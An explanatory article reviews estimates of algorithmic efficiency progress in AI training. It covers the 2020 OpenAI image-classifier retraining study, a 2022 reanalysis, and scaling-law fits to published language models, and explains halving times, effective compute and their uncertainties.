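# How fast algorithms for language models improve: the estimates and their evidence

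## What the yearly rate means and how hardware is kept out of it

Algorithmic progress in AI is the fall over time in the computation needed to train a model to a fixed level of performance. Researchers usually state it as a yearly factor. At 3x a year, a developer needs a third as much computation as a year earlier to train an equally good model, regardless of which chips the developer uses.

Published estimates of the yearly factor vary widely. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) found about 1.7x a year for image classifiers. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) found a little under 3x for language models between 2012 and 2023. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) also gives 3x but treats anything from 2x to 6x as possible. Anson Ho, who co-wrote the 2024 paper,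 guessed around 10x in a February 2026 newsletter from the research group Epoch AI, with an 80% interval from 2x to 50x.

Some of this spread comes from a lack of data. To estimate the rate from existing models, an analyst needs to know how much computation went into each one, how well it performs and when it came out. Developers often keep the amount of computation secret, and benchmarks become too easy within a few years, so the datasets are small. The studies also measure different kinds of performance, such as errors in labelling images, prediction of text and scores on exam-like tests. Some count better data as progress, while others try to hold it fixed. A yearly factor means little unless the reader knows which kind of performance and what scale of training it refers to.

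### Compute, loss and scaling laws

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The unit is the floating-point operation (FLOP), which is one addition or multiplication. For a language model, a standard approximation is C ≈ 6ND, where C is training compute, N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training text. Training a model with 10 billion parameters on 200 billion tokens therefore takes about 1.2 × 10²² FLOP. The count normally covers the final training run but not the experiments before it.

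Developers train language models in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token in a large body of text. Post-training then shapes its behaviour and reasoning, for instance by rewarding correct solutions to problems. Most of the evidence concerns pretraining, because developers publish little about the compute they use for post-training.

The natural measure for pretraining is loss, which is how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. The less probability the model assigned to the token that came next, the higher the loss. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, so a loss of 2.8 corresponds to a perplexity of about 16, the uncertainty of a choice among 16 equally likely tokens.

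Loss falls in a regular way as models and datasets grow, and a scaling law is a formula that researchers fit to this regularity. Ho and colleagues start from one that Hoffmann and colleagues published in 2022:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here E is the value that no model can get below on the given text. The second term shrinks as the model gets larger, and the third shrinks as the training text gets longer. A, B, α and β are constants that the researchers estimate from data. Bengio and colleagues caution that such laws are observed regularities that may fail at untried scales, and that they predict technical scores rather than usefulness.

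### A gain as the distance between two curves

Suppose that a training recipe from 2022 and another from 2024 produce the following losses. The numbers are invented.

| Training compute (FLOP) | Loss with the 2022 recipe | Loss with the 2024 recipe |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 × 10²⁰ | 2.92 | 2.80 |
| 10²¹ | 2.80 | 2.68 |
| 4 × 10²¹ | 2.68 | 2.56 |

On a graph of loss against compute, with compute on a logarithmic horizontal axis, each recipe is a downward-sloping line, and the newer recipe's line lies to the left of the older one's. The 2022 recipe needs 10²¹ FLOP to reach a loss of 2.80, and the 2024 recipe needs a quarter of that, so the horizontal distance between the lines is a factor of 4. This factor is the compute-efficiency gain, or how many times as much compute the older recipe would need to match the newer one. A 4x gain over two years is 2x a year, compounded.

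The gain can also be measured vertically, as the drop in loss at a fixed amount of compute. At 10²¹ FLOP, the newer recipe reaches a loss of 2.68, compared with 2.80 for the older one. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimates both the reduction in compute for the same capability and the increase in capability for the same compute. The vertical gap tends to look small. In the table it is an 11% reduction in perplexity, and Ho and colleagues equate a year of pretraining progress, which they estimate as a factor of nearly 3 in compute, with a reduction of around 10%.

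Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since a reference date. A 2024 run that reaches a loss of 2.68 with 10²¹ FLOP has an effective compute of 4 × 10²¹ FLOP in 2022 terms, because reaching the same loss with the 2022 recipe would take that much compute.

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) defines the gain from an older algorithm A to a newer one A′ in general form, as a function f(C) such that A′ with compute C/f(C) performs as well as A with compute C. In the table, f equals 4 everywhere because the lines are parallel. Real lines may not be parallel. The gain from a scale-dependent improvement changes, and usually grows, with the amount of compute, so any single factor holds only at one scale.

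### Halving times and yearly factors

Many studies report a halving time, the number of months T in which the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance falls by half. (Some call it a doubling time, because efficiency doubles.) A year contains 12/T halvings, so efficiency improves by a factor of 2^(12/T) a year. Hernandez and Brown's halving time of 16 months gives 2^0.75, or 1.68x a year. Ho and colleagues' headline estimate of 8 months gives 2^1.5, or 2.83x. Conversely, an improvement of 10x a year means a halving time of 3.6 months.

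A few months' uncertainty in the doubling time compounds into a large uncertainty in efficiency gains over several years. Ho and colleagues estimate a doubling time of eight months, with a 95% interval of about 5 to 14 months, which is equivalent to a gain of between 5.3x and 1.8x a year. Over five years, efficiency would increase about 20-fold at the slow end of that interval and about 4,100-fold at the fast end.

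### Spending, chips and algorithms

A developer whose new model beats last year's may have spent more money, bought better chips or used better algorithms. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, describe this as a chain of two conversions. Hardware price performance turns dollars into operations, and algorithmic efficiency turns operations into performance. Growth in effective compute is then a product:

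growth in effective compute = growth in spending × growth in operations per dollar × compute-efficiency gain

A rate that compares numbers of operations (FLOP) excludes chip improvements, because a better chip performs 10²¹ operations faster or for less money but doesn't change their number. A rate measured in dollars or hours includes those improvements. According to Hernandez and Brown, a fall in the dollar cost of training combines the effects of better algorithms, better chips, cheaper cloud rental and fuller use of each chip. Their example is the DAWNBench contest, where entrants cut the cost of training an image classifier to a set accuracy from $2,323 to $12.60, a factor of 184. The number of operations needed for that accuracy had fallen only about tenfold over four years.

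Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, as updated in November 2026, gives current values for the first two factors. The cost of frontier training runs grows 3.5x a year, and the performance of AI chips per dollar grows 1.49x. Their product is 5.2x, close to the 5x a year by which training compute has grown. This check is rough because the compute trend starts in 2020 and the chip trend in 2023. With training compute growing 5x a year, effective compute grows 15x a year if algorithms contribute another 3x, and 50x if they contribute 10x.

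Chip performance per dollar grew 1.49x a year, doubling in about 21 months, which is slower than even the 16-month doubling in algorithmic efficiency for image classifiers. Epoch AI derived the chip trend from the chips sold in each quarter from 2023 to 2025, using the peak speeds on their specification sheets, and gives a 90% interval of 1.36x to 1.66x. Performance per dollar hardly changed until mid-2024, then grew at about 2x a year as buyers switched to Nvidia's Blackwell generation.

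Algorithmic gains also take effect faster than hardware gains in *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, because software improvements apply immediately to every chip in use, while hardware improvements apply only to new chips.

### Precision, utilization and kernels

Some ways of getting more out of a chip, such as low-precision arithmetic, fit neither category. Low-precision arithmetic stores each number in fewer bits, for example 8 or 4 where 16 was usual. The number of operations stays the same, but a chip built for the format performs more of them per second and uses less energy on each. *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025) describes a 12-billion-parameter model trained on 10 trillion tokens in Nvidia's 4-bit format. Its loss closely tracked that of an 8-bit reference model, though the 4-bit model was slightly worse at coding.

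Training at lower precision requires both a chip that supports the format and changes to the training recipe. *What Matters for NVFP4 Training* (2026) showed, in experiments on models of 8 and 30 billion parameters, that selected layers must stay in higher precision if accuracy is to recover at scale. Accounts of progress differ on how to classify the gain. Pilz and colleagues count it as hardware progress, crediting chip specialization, including lower precision, with up to a tenfold improvement in price performance. Hernandez and Brown leave it out of their algorithmic estimate. Epoch AI's chip trend also largely omits it, because the measure multiplies a chip's speed by the bit width of the format, so running twice as fast on numbers half as wide leaves the result unchanged.

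Utilization is the share of a chip's theoretical peak speed that a training run achieves. *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power for Energy-Aware Simulation* (2026) has the usual formula:

utilization = tokens per second × operations per token ÷ peak operations per second

Meta's Llama 3.1 reached 38% to 43% utilization on Nvidia H100 chips, a range that *Benchmarking Distilled Language Models* (2026) uses to convert FLOP into chip-hours. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) reports that the developers' optimizations brought pretraining of Beam, a more recent model, to 21% on the newer B300. On chips with a peak of 10¹⁵ operations per second, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP takes about 690,000 chip-hours at 40% utilization and twice as many at 20%. Raising utilization from 20% to 40% therefore halves the bill without changing the FLOP count.

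Utilization can still distort a FLOP-based estimate when a developer discloses its chips and training time but not the number of operations. Outsiders then estimate the operations by multiplying chip-hours by peak speed and an assumed utilization. If they assume 40% and actual utilization is 20%, their estimate is twice the compute the model used.

Kernels are the small programs that carry out basic operations on a chip. FlashAttention, for example, reorganizes one step of the computation so that the chip moves less data to and from memory. Gundlach and colleagues note that this saves time and energy without changing the FLOP count. Ho and colleagues mention FlashAttention among algorithmic advances, but their measure is based on parameters and tokens, so it cannot directly reflect these savings. Rates in FLOP therefore miss part of what better software saves. Hernandez and Brown cite precision,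 utilization and kernels among the reasons their estimate of the total gain, 44x over seven years, may be too low.

### Better data, and the cost of running a model

In the broad sense, algorithmic progress includes better data. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* page groups algorithms, data quality and training techniques together because all of them let a developer reach the same capability with less compute. The narrow sense covers only training methods: the architecture of the model, the optimizer (the rule that adjusts its parameters) and the training procedure. Ho and colleagues could not separate the effect of better data from that of better training methods, because either could explain why a newer model needs less text than an older one. In the Epoch AI newsletter, Anson Ho leans towards data as the larger source of progress and says the name "algorithmic progress" is probably a misnomer.

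Distillation means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. The usual count of training compute leaves out the compute used to train the stronger model, so distillation produces catch-up progress, a fall in the compute needed to repeat an ability that some model already has. It does much less for frontier progress, the gain from better algorithms in the most capable new models, because those models have no stronger model to learn from.

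All of this concerns training. Hernandez and Brown set aside the efficiency of running a finished model because they cared more about which systems people could build than about what those systems cost to run. Efficiency in training and efficiency in running can move in opposite directions. For example, a developer may train a small model on far more text than is optimal under a scaling law, using more compute in training so that each later answer takes less. Market prices follow the cost of running models. *The Price of Progress* (2025) reports that the price of a given benchmark score falls 5x to 10x a year, but this figure still includes the effects of cheaper hardware and commercial pressures.

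The evidence on the yearly rate comes from several kinds of work:

- Researchers retrain old and new models and count the operations each needs for the same result.
- Statisticians fit scaling laws with a time trend to published models, or track the least compute that has sufficed for each level of capability.
- Experimenters train rival architectures or datasets side by side, or run ablations, which remove or revert one component to measure what it contributed.
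- Contestants race to a fixed loss on fixed hardware.
- Analysts compare models before and after post-training, and follow the prices that users pay.
- AI companies publish figures of their own, or mention them in passing.

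## Retraining old and new image classifiers: the 2020 OpenAI estimate

The most direct evidence comes from retraining. At OpenAI in 2020, Hernandez and Brown trained old and new image classifiers, which assign labels to photographs, to the same accuracy. The compute needed fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019, or by a factor of about 1.7 a year. This rate is for image classifiers, not language models.

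"Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks" held accuracy fixed because a reduction in operations is easier to interpret than a gain in accuracy. In the paper's example, going from 94.99% to 99.99% is far more impressive than going from 89% to 94%, though both add five points.

### Matching AlexNet

The standard was AlexNet, the 2012 neural network that started the current wave of interest in the field. Its developers trained it on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs in about 1,000 categories. Hernandez and Brown trained a copy of AlexNet and took its final score, 79.1% top-5 accuracy, as the target. (Top-5 accuracy is the share of test photographs for which the right label is among the model's five best guesses.) They then worked out how much training 15 other models needed to reach the same score:

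training compute = operations per image × images per epoch × epochs needed

An epoch is one pass through the training set, here 1.28 million images. AlexNet uses 0.77 billion operations per image and needed 90 epochs. EfficientNet-b0, a 2019 design, uses 0.39 billion and needed 4. Each epoch has the same number of images for both, so the gain is (90 × 0.77) ÷ (4 × 0.39), or about 44.

The counts per image cover only the forward pass, in which the model produces its guess. Training also requires a backward pass, which calculates how to adjust the model and takes about twice as much computation. Including it triples every total and leaves the ratios unchanged. OpenAI's *Algorithmic Efficiency SOTA Submissions* (2020), a public table of efficiency records, lists totals equivalent to 2.7 × 10¹⁷ FLOP for AlexNet and 6 × 10¹⁵ FLOP for EfficientNet-b0.

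For most of the models, Hernandez and Brown used open-source re-implementations with the suggested settings and did little tuning. They tried other learning rates (the size of the adjustments made at each step) on one model, ResNet-18, and the suggested ones worked best. The EfficientNet figures came from that model's own developers. Six models held the efficiency record at some point:

| Model | Date | Epochs needed | Billions of operations per image | Gain from fewer epochs | Gain from cheaper epochs | Total gain |
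|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | June 2012 | 90 | 0.77 | 1.0x | 1.0x | 1.0x |
| GoogLeNet | September 2014 | 8 | 2.00 | 11x | 0.38x | 4.3x |
| MobileNet v1 | April 2017 | 11 | 0.57 | 8.2x | 1.35x | 11x |
| ShuffleNet v1 | July 2017 | 24 | 0.14 | 3.8x | 5.5x | 21x |
| ShuffleNet v2 | June 2018 | 20 | 0.14 | 4.5x | 5.5x | 25x |
| EfficientNet-b0 | May 2019 | 4 | 0.39 | 22x | 2.0x | 44x |

The networks reduced training computation in different ways. GoogLeNet used more than twice as many operations per image as AlexNet but needed far fewer passes over the training images. The ShuffleNets needed more passes than GoogLeNet, but each pass took very little computation.

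Every model learned from the same photographs, so the 44x figure includes no gains from better data. It measures only training methods, unlike most of the later figures for language models.

The target also favours small networks such as MobileNet and ShuffleNet, which were designed for mobile devices and can reach 79.1% with little compute. Some larger models saved little or no compute in reaching AlexNet's accuracy, though they ended up much more accurate. Hernandez and Brown calculated that VGG-11 used 38% more compute than AlexNet to reach that level, and ResNet-50 used a little under half as much. Shrinking ResNet-50 to a more suitable size improved its efficiency at this target by another 2.1x.

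Hernandez and Brown ran only a few ablations, so their account of the causes is tentative. They credit five things:

- sparsity, meaning networks with fewer connections between their parts
- batch normalization, which rescales the signals inside the network during training
- residual connections, which let signals skip layers
- automated search for architectures
- better choices of model size

Their evidence is partly indirect. The developers of batch normalization had reported a 14-fold saving on another network, and EfficientNet, which relied on architecture search, was 1.8x as efficient as ShuffleNet. The combined gain from such improvements need not equal the product of their separate factors. When the pair tried to train a ShuffleNet without batch normalization, it did not learn at all.

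### From 44x to a yearly rate

AlexNet and EfficientNet are almost exactly seven years apart. A 44x improvement over seven years works out to 44^(1/7), or 1.72x, per year. Hernandez and Brown's 16-month halving time gives a slightly lower rate, 1.68x, because of rounding. A 44x improvement is 5.46 halvings, or one every 15.4 months over 84 months. One of their tables gives the period as six years, which would raise the rate to 1.88x, but the models' dates support seven.

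The rounded figure is the one that others cited. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, later used 1.68x as a baseline before guessing that the rate had reached about 4x. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) sets his guess beside the estimates for language models.

### Faster gains in translation and games

Hernandez and Brown also made rough estimates for other tasks. The closest to language modelling was machine translation from English to French, where they compared the 2017 Transformer, the architecture behind most of today's language models, with a 2014 system called Seq2Seq. They did not retrain either one. Seq2Seq had taken an estimated 4.0 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. The smaller version of the Transformer took 3.3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP in all and, according to its developers, matched Seq2Seq about 20% of the way through:

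4.0 × 10¹⁹ ÷ (0.20 × 3.3 × 10¹⁸) = 61

A 61-fold gain in three years works out to 3.9x a year, more than twice the rate for images. A second comparison found a 9x gain in one year, based on a larger Transformer that matched GNMT, a translation system from 2016, after completing 68% of its training.

Both results depend on the Transformer, then a new architecture, and a period that ends with a breakthrough will show a high rate of improvement. OpenAI's table also lists the Seq2Seq entry as an ensemble, a group of models whose outputs are combined, so part of the 61x may reflect the Transformer's ability to reach the score as a single model. The comparison suggests that language tasks had seen faster progress than image classification, but two pairs of systems are too few to establish a trend.

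The figures for games cover even shorter periods. The full training run of AlphaZero, a Go program from the AI company DeepMind, used 4.4 times less compute than that of its predecessor, AlphaGo Zero. AlphaZero matched the older program after 390,000 of its 700,000 training steps, so the compute needed to reach that level fell about 8x in a year. OpenAI retrained OpenAI Five, its system for the video game Dota 2, and reached the same skill with a fifth of the compute. The retraining came two months after the original according to the paper, but three months after it according to OpenAI's announcement.

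A fivefold gain every two months would compound to more than 15,000x in a year, so the Dota figure can't serve as a long-run rate. The original system had also trained for ten months while the game's makers changed the rules about every two weeks, and adapting to those changes used an unknown amount of compute. Hernandez and Brown say that the Go and Dota results mostly reflect single research groups improving their own work, and they place these results in a different regime from image classification and translation. They add that further gains of only 3x in Go and 5x in Dota over five years would still put both ahead of image classification.

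Progress in this kind of learning looks slower over a longer period. Ho and colleagues cite 2021 work by Dorner, which found that sample efficiency doubled every 5 to 18 months, or grew by 5.3x to 1.6x a year. Sample efficiency reflects how much experience a program needs to learn a task, so these figures are not directly comparable with savings in FLOP.

### Moore's Law and effective compute

Hernandez and Brown compared their 44x with the 11x that Moore's Law would have given over the same seven years. Moore's Law originally described the number of transistors on a chip, but OpenAI uses the name for a doubling every two years in the computation a dollar buys, which gives 2^3.5, or 11x. This figure extrapolates a historical trend that OpenAI acknowledges had recently slowed, so it does not measure how much the chips that AI developers bought actually improved.

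The two gains multiply, so together they would cut the cost of training by a factor of about 480.

Hernandez and Brown point to similar rates of improvement in commercial programs for mixed-integer programming, a type of optimization problem used in planning. On fixed hardware, these programs doubled in speed every 13 months for about two decades, becoming roughly 500,000 times faster. However, the head of a company that sold such programs had designed the benchmark and done the analysis. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2022) cites a later study covering 2001 to 2020 that found an improvement of only about 50x for the same type of problem. It also cites a survey in which around half of all families of algorithms showed little or no improvement. A rate of 1.7x a year is therefore plausible for software that attracts heavy investment, but it doesn't apply to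 software in general.

Hernandez and Brown then combined their result with an earlier OpenAI estimate that the compute in the largest training runs had grown 300,000-fold between 2012 and 2018. ShuffleNet v2 had made training 25 times as efficient by 2018, so they multiplied the two:

300,000 × 25 = 7.5 million

This is their estimate of how much effective compute grew for the largest experiments. The baseline is 2012 models scaled up with more data and some tuning, but no new ideas.

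Hernandez and Brown call this part of their paper more speculative than the rest. It applies a gain measured on a small image classifier to game-playing and language systems trained with vastly more compute. The 25x estimate is too low if methods save more compute at large scale than at small scale, and it may be too high if the image gains don't carry over to other tasks. They expected it to be too low, mainly because progress had been faster in translation and games.

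### How sensitive the 44x is

AlexNet had nearly levelled off after 62 of its 90 training epochs, when it scored 78.8%, only 0.3 points below its final score. Hernandez and Brown calculate that if its developers had stopped there, the overall gain would have been 30x, or 1.63x a year, instead of 44x.

EfficientNet's total depends on a count of only four epochs, so one more epoch would lower the gain to 36x and one fewer would raise it to 59x. EfficientNet's developers also shortened the run's warmup from five epochs to one. Warmup is an initial phase in which the learning rate rises gradually, and at its original length the model would still have been in that phase at epoch 4.

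The learning-rate schedule had a larger effect on the models that Hernandez and Brown trained themselves. The standard schedule cut the rate tenfold every 30 epochs, and accuracy jumped after each cut. Many models therefore reached the target at epoch 31, regardless of their design. Hernandez and Brown replaced the steps with a smooth decline for every model except AlexNet. This often raised the measured efficiency by 2x to 4x, while final accuracy barely changed.

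The change makes sense because the stepped schedule hid real differences between designs. But it means that a modest choice about settings can matter as much as about two and a half years of the measured trend, which is how long a factor of 4 takes at 1.7x a year.

To check whether the choice of target mattered, the pair repeated the comparison at a higher level, the 92.9% top-5 accuracy of ResNet-50. EfficientNet reached it with a tenth of the compute, and they calculated a halving time of 17 months. They were surprised that this was so close to the 16 months from the first comparison, because they had worried that the rate would depend heavily on the level of performance. However, the supporting figures are inconsistent. OpenAI's table lists 17 units of compute for ResNet-50 and 0.75 for EfficientNet, which is a ratio of 23, but the stated gain is 10x. A gain of 23x in four years would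 mean a halving time of under 11 months.

These results rest on a few models and tasks. Hernandez and Brown chose problems that had attracted heavy investment and where researchers agreed that progress had been great, and they left open whether other tasks would show similar rates. OpenAI planned to extend the evidence by inviting researchers to submit new records to its public table. When an index of open-source projects copied the table in January 2025, the table had not changed since June 2020.

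Even so, Hernandez and Brown thought 44x was probably an underestimate. AlexNet's developers had tuned it for its own final accuracy, while later developers had tuned their models for higher accuracy. Tuning the later models for AlexNet's accuracy could only have made them more efficient at reaching it. The copy of AlexNet also started from better initial values than the 2012 original, which made AlexNet look more efficient than it was.

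They gave most weight to a different omission, AlexNet's own contribution. The measurement starts with AlexNet, so the 44x covers only later reductions in the compute needed to match its accuracy. No earlier system had reached that accuracy, and matching it with the methods of 2011 might have taken an enormous amount of compute. They suggested that scaling up DQN, an early game-learning program, to the level of the Go program AlphaGo could easily have taken 1,000 or more times the compute AlphaGo used. They thought new abilities like these might represent efficiency gains of 100x or more. These figures are guesses, since nobody ran the older methods at such scales.

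EfficientNet's compute total also excludes the search that produced its architecture, so the comparison overstates the newer model's efficiency. Other advances made training more stable and so reduced the number of failed attempts, but the 44x figure does not include the compute this avoided. Hernandez and Brown did not estimate the size of either effect.

### Erdil and Besiroglu's reanalysis

In 2022, Erdil and Besiroglu estimated the rate of algorithmic progress on ImageNet without retraining any models. They collected the published accuracy, training compute, training-set size and year of around a hundred models and fitted a formula to them. Unlike Hernandez and Brown, they excluded re-implementations, which they considered unreliable, and models found by architecture search. The exclusion of architecture search appears to rule out EfficientNet.

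Their measure was top-1 accuracy, which counts only the model's first guess. In simplified notation, the formula is:

accuracy = σ(C) × σ(D)

C = a + b × (year − 2012) + c × ln(compute)

The function σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1, the range of possible accuracies. D has the same form as C, with the number of training images in place of compute. A low value of either C or D limits accuracy, so a model needs both enough compute and enough data.

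The coefficient b measures algorithmic progress because it captures how accuracy rises over time when compute and data stay the same. A year of progress adds b to C and a doubling of compute adds c × ln 2, so algorithmic progress is equivalent to doubling compute every (c × ln 2)/b years. The fitted values, 0.159 for b and 0.154 for c, give about 8 months. Erdil and Besiroglu repeated the fit on many random resamplings of the data and got an average of 9 months, with a 95% interval from about 4 to 25 months.

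Doubling every nine months is 2.5x a year, and the interval runs from 1.4x to roughly 10x a year. *GATE* uses the central value, as 0.4 orders of magnitude a year. The 2020 study's doubling time of 16 months is well within the interval, so the two results are compatible. The interval also includes the two-year doubling of Moore's Law, so we can't tell from these data whether algorithms improved faster than chips.

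The interval is wide because several quite different sets of coefficients fitted the data about equally well, and Erdil and Besiroglu had to add prior assumptions to keep the estimates plausible. Their formula also assumes a constant rate of progress, because they had too few models to estimate a separate rate for each year. They warn against treating this assumption as evidence that the rate was constant.

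They used the same fit to divide the credit for higher accuracy. The split depends on the order in which the year, the compute and the data are changed, so they averaged over every possible order, a method known as Shapley values. Epoch AI summarizes the result as roughly 45% from more compute, 45% from better algorithms and 10% from more data. The shares vary with the models compared. Algorithms account for 71% of the improvement from AlexNet to ResNeXt-101, but only 25% from ResNeXt-101 to the later BiT-L, whose developers used much more compute and data.

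Most of the algorithmic gain appeared in the compute term, with little sign that newer methods made better use of a given number of images. That finding is weak. One of the paper's authors explained in *Revisiting algorithmic progress*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, that more than half of the models had used exactly the same training set, which left the formula's estimates about data very uncertain.

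The same author called ImageNet a bad benchmark and said it was chosen because only an old test had results for old models. Researchers had spent years adapting their methods to it, and some of that work does not transfer. For example, training a model to resist deliberately misleading images lowers its ImageNet score but can make it better at other tasks. Some of the measured progress may therefore apply only to ImageNet. Researchers could also test each idea on the benchmark and get immediate feedback, which is harder for broader abilities. The author advised against basing forecasts of advanced AI on a point estimate of about one doubling a year. Ajeya Cotra had already made a similar allowance by halving the 2020 rate in a forecast based on biological anchors, which compares AI training with the computation done by brains and evolution.

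### The choice of threshold

Erdil and Besiroglu's main criticism of the 2020 method concerns its fixed target. If the target is easy, an old model can reach it with a little more compute, and the newer methods seem to save little. If the target is close to the best accuracy yet achieved, the old model may need an astronomical amount of compute, or may never get there, and nearly all the improvement looks algorithmic. To show the effect, they estimated halving times at five levels of top-1 accuracy. The yearly factors follow from the halving times:

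| Target (top-1 accuracy) | Halving time (months) | Yearly factor |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 7.72 | 2.9x |
| 70% | 7.46 | 3.1x |
| 80% | 6.71 | 3.5x |
| 84% | 5.35 | 4.7x |
| 88% | 0.67 | about 250,000x |

The halving time falls by a factor of more than ten from the top row to the bottom, and almost all of that drop comes from the last row. Between 60% and 84% accuracy, it falls by about a third. The 88% target lies just above the 87% that the best models trained on ImageNet alone had achieved, and a rate of 250,000x a year has no practical meaning. The choice of threshold therefore has a moderate effect on the estimate across most of the range but dominates it near the highest accuracy achieved.

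Erdil and Besiroglu attribute part of the gap between their halving time of 9 months and Hernandez and Brown's 16 months to the low accuracy threshold. Their own table gives little support for this. AlexNet's top-1 accuracy was about 63%, and at that level the table implies a halving time of between 7 and 8 months, about half of Hernandez and Brown's figure. Most of the gap must come from something else, such as the different selection of models or the use of published results instead of retraining.

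They also suggest that the re-implementations used newer software libraries, which would make the old models look too efficient. But faster libraries don't change the FLOP count, so they can't have directly affected the 2020 comparison. They could have affected Erdil and Besiroglu's own data, where some compute figures may rest on an assumed utilization. If better libraries raised the true utilization, newer models would have seemed to use fewer operations than they did.

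Some methods help only in large models, so a test at the level of AlexNet will also miss them. Erdil and Besiroglu give an example from the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who in 2022 rebuilt a 1989 network for reading handwritten digits. Modern techniques cut its error rate by more than half with no extra data or compute, but a miniature version of the Vision Transformer, a leading design for large image models, performed poorly when limited to the 1989 network's compute. Gundlach and colleagues show that the choice of old model matters too, because the same series of advances can look exponential against one baseline and flat against another.

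Hernandez and Brown had recognized part of the problem, and recommended looking at the whole curve of performance against compute where a comparison at one level of performance would yield an astronomical number. Erdil and Besiroglu's formula estimates such a curve for image classifiers, and they later worked with Ho and colleagues to fit one to language models.

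## Fitting scaling laws to published language models

Ho and colleagues applied Erdil and Besiroglu's statistical method to language models. They collected published results for 231 models from 2012 to 2023 and fitted a scaling law with a time trend. They estimated a halving time of about eight months, but this figure is very uncertain. The interval they stated was wider in the final version of the paper, for NeurIPS 2024, than in the first version, from March 2024.

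### The models and their scores

Each model's score is its perplexity on WikiText-103, WikiText-2 or Penn Treebank, three standard collections of English text. The two WikiText collections come from Wikipedia and share the same test articles. Researchers have reported perplexity on these texts for many years, so an analyst can compare a 2012 recurrent network, which reads text one word at a time, with a large transformer from the 2020s.

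Ho and colleagues found about 410 models in 226 papers, and ran the tests themselves for 25 models. Only 231 models had a known perplexity, publication date, number of parameters and training text size, all of which the fit requires. For the main analysis they kept at most three models from any one paper, so that a paper with many similar models would not count too heavily. They left out distilled models, compressed models and models that look up stored text while predicting, because they expected these to scale differently. The estimate therefore omits any gains from distillation, and it also excludes gains from better chips because it counts operations.

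The scores are not fully comparable. Switching from whole words to pieces of words cut the perplexity of one older network by about 30%. Including Wikipedia and other high-quality text in a training set of the same size lowered the WikiText perplexity of a 1.3-billion-parameter model from 8.27 to 5.59. A year of algorithmic progress lowers perplexity by about 10%, so either change had a larger effect than three years of measured progress. Ho and colleagues reply that changes in testing are unlikely to produce a 10% improvement every year. Their argument is reasonable for a trend over 11 years, but a one-time shift could distort the rate over a shorter period.

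### A scaling law with a date in it

Ho and colleagues started from Hoffmann and colleagues' scaling law and replaced the parameters N and training tokens D with "effective" quantities that grow with the calendar:

N_eff = N × e^(g_N × (Y − Y₀))

D_eff = D × e^(g_D × (Y − Y₀))

L = E + A/N_eff^α + B/D_eff^β

Y is the model's publication date in years, Y₀ is a reference date, and g_N and g_D are the yearly growth rates of effective parameters and effective data. The other symbols mean the same as in the original law. The exponents α and β set how fast the loss falls as parameters and data increase, and E is the irreducible loss, which no model can get below.

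If g_D is 0.69, for example, effective data doubles every year, so a model trained on 1 billion tokens does as well as an otherwise identical model from a year earlier trained on 2 billion.

The halving time follows in two steps. Effective data doubles when e^(g_D × t) equals 2, which takes t = ln 2 ÷ g_D years, and the same holds for parameters. Training compute is about 6ND, so effective compute grows at the sum of the two rates:

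halving time in years = ln 2 ÷ (g_N + g_D)

The fit estimates the exponents α and β and the yearly decline in each term of the loss. Dividing each decline by its exponent gives the growth rate. In the first version, Ho and colleagues estimated a yearly decline of 0.004 and an exponent of 0.068 for parameters, which makes g_N about 0.06. For data they estimated 0.036 and 0.040, which makes g_D 0.90. The two rates sum to 0.96, which gives a halving time of 8.7 months, or 2.6x a year. They reported 8.4 months because they took the median over 100 random resamplings of the data.

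Dividing by such small exponents magnifies any error. If β were 0.030 instead of 0.040, a difference within its standard error, g_D would rise to 1.2 and the yearly factor to 3.5x.

### Choosing among model forms

Ho and colleagues tried 15 versions of the formula. In some, progress affected only parameters or only data. Others gave each test text its own constants, gave transformers their own exponents, or let the exponents change over time. Ho and colleagues combined each version with six strengths of regularization, a penalty that pulls coefficients towards zero, for a total of 90 combinations.

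They compared the combinations by leave-one-out cross-validation, which means fitting the formula to every model but one, predicting the missing model's loss, and repeating this for each model. Their preferred form has separate values of A and B for each test text but uses the same exponents and growth rates for all the texts. Its predictions accounted for about 91% of the variation in held-out losses. Another form predicted slightly better, but it had two more parameters and gave a different rate of progress for each text, so they chose the simpler one.

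Cross-validation gives good evidence that some progress occurred, because formulas without a time trend predicted clearly worse. It gives much weaker evidence about the rate. The versions with changing or transformer-specific exponents explained 88% to 91% of the variation, almost as much as the preferred form, and the forms imply a wide range of halving times.

The estimates depend heavily on judgement about which formula to use. A simpler formula, which uses total compute instead of separating parameters from data, gave halving times of one to five months. Ho and colleagues rejected it, partly because it predicted poorly. Its average squared error was 0.72 in the paper's first version, compared with around 0.05 for the other formulas. In the final version its error is only 0.055, lower than for the formulas with no term for progress, though the text still calls it far worse than the rest.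 Their stronger reason is that a formula based on compute alone would rate a model with one parameter and 10²⁴ training tokens as highly as one with a trillion parameters and a trillion tokens.

### Eight months and its changing interval

Both versions give a headline estimate of about eight months, but the interval in the abstract is 5 to 14 months in the first version and about 2 to 22 months in the final one. The first is a 95% interval for the preferred formula alone, while the second is a 90% interval that pools the estimates from many formulas.

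| Version and method | Median halving time (months) | Yearly factor | 90% interval (months) | 95% interval (months) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First, preferred formula | 8.4 | 2.7x | not given | 4.5 to 14.3 |
| First, ten best fits pooled | 7.8 | 2.9x | not given | 1.5 to 17.6 |
| Final, preferred formula | 6.1 | 3.9x | 3.3 to 11.3 | 2.4 to 14.8 |
| Final, formulas pooled | 7.5 | 3.0x | 1.7 to 22.5 | 0.9 to 24.6 |

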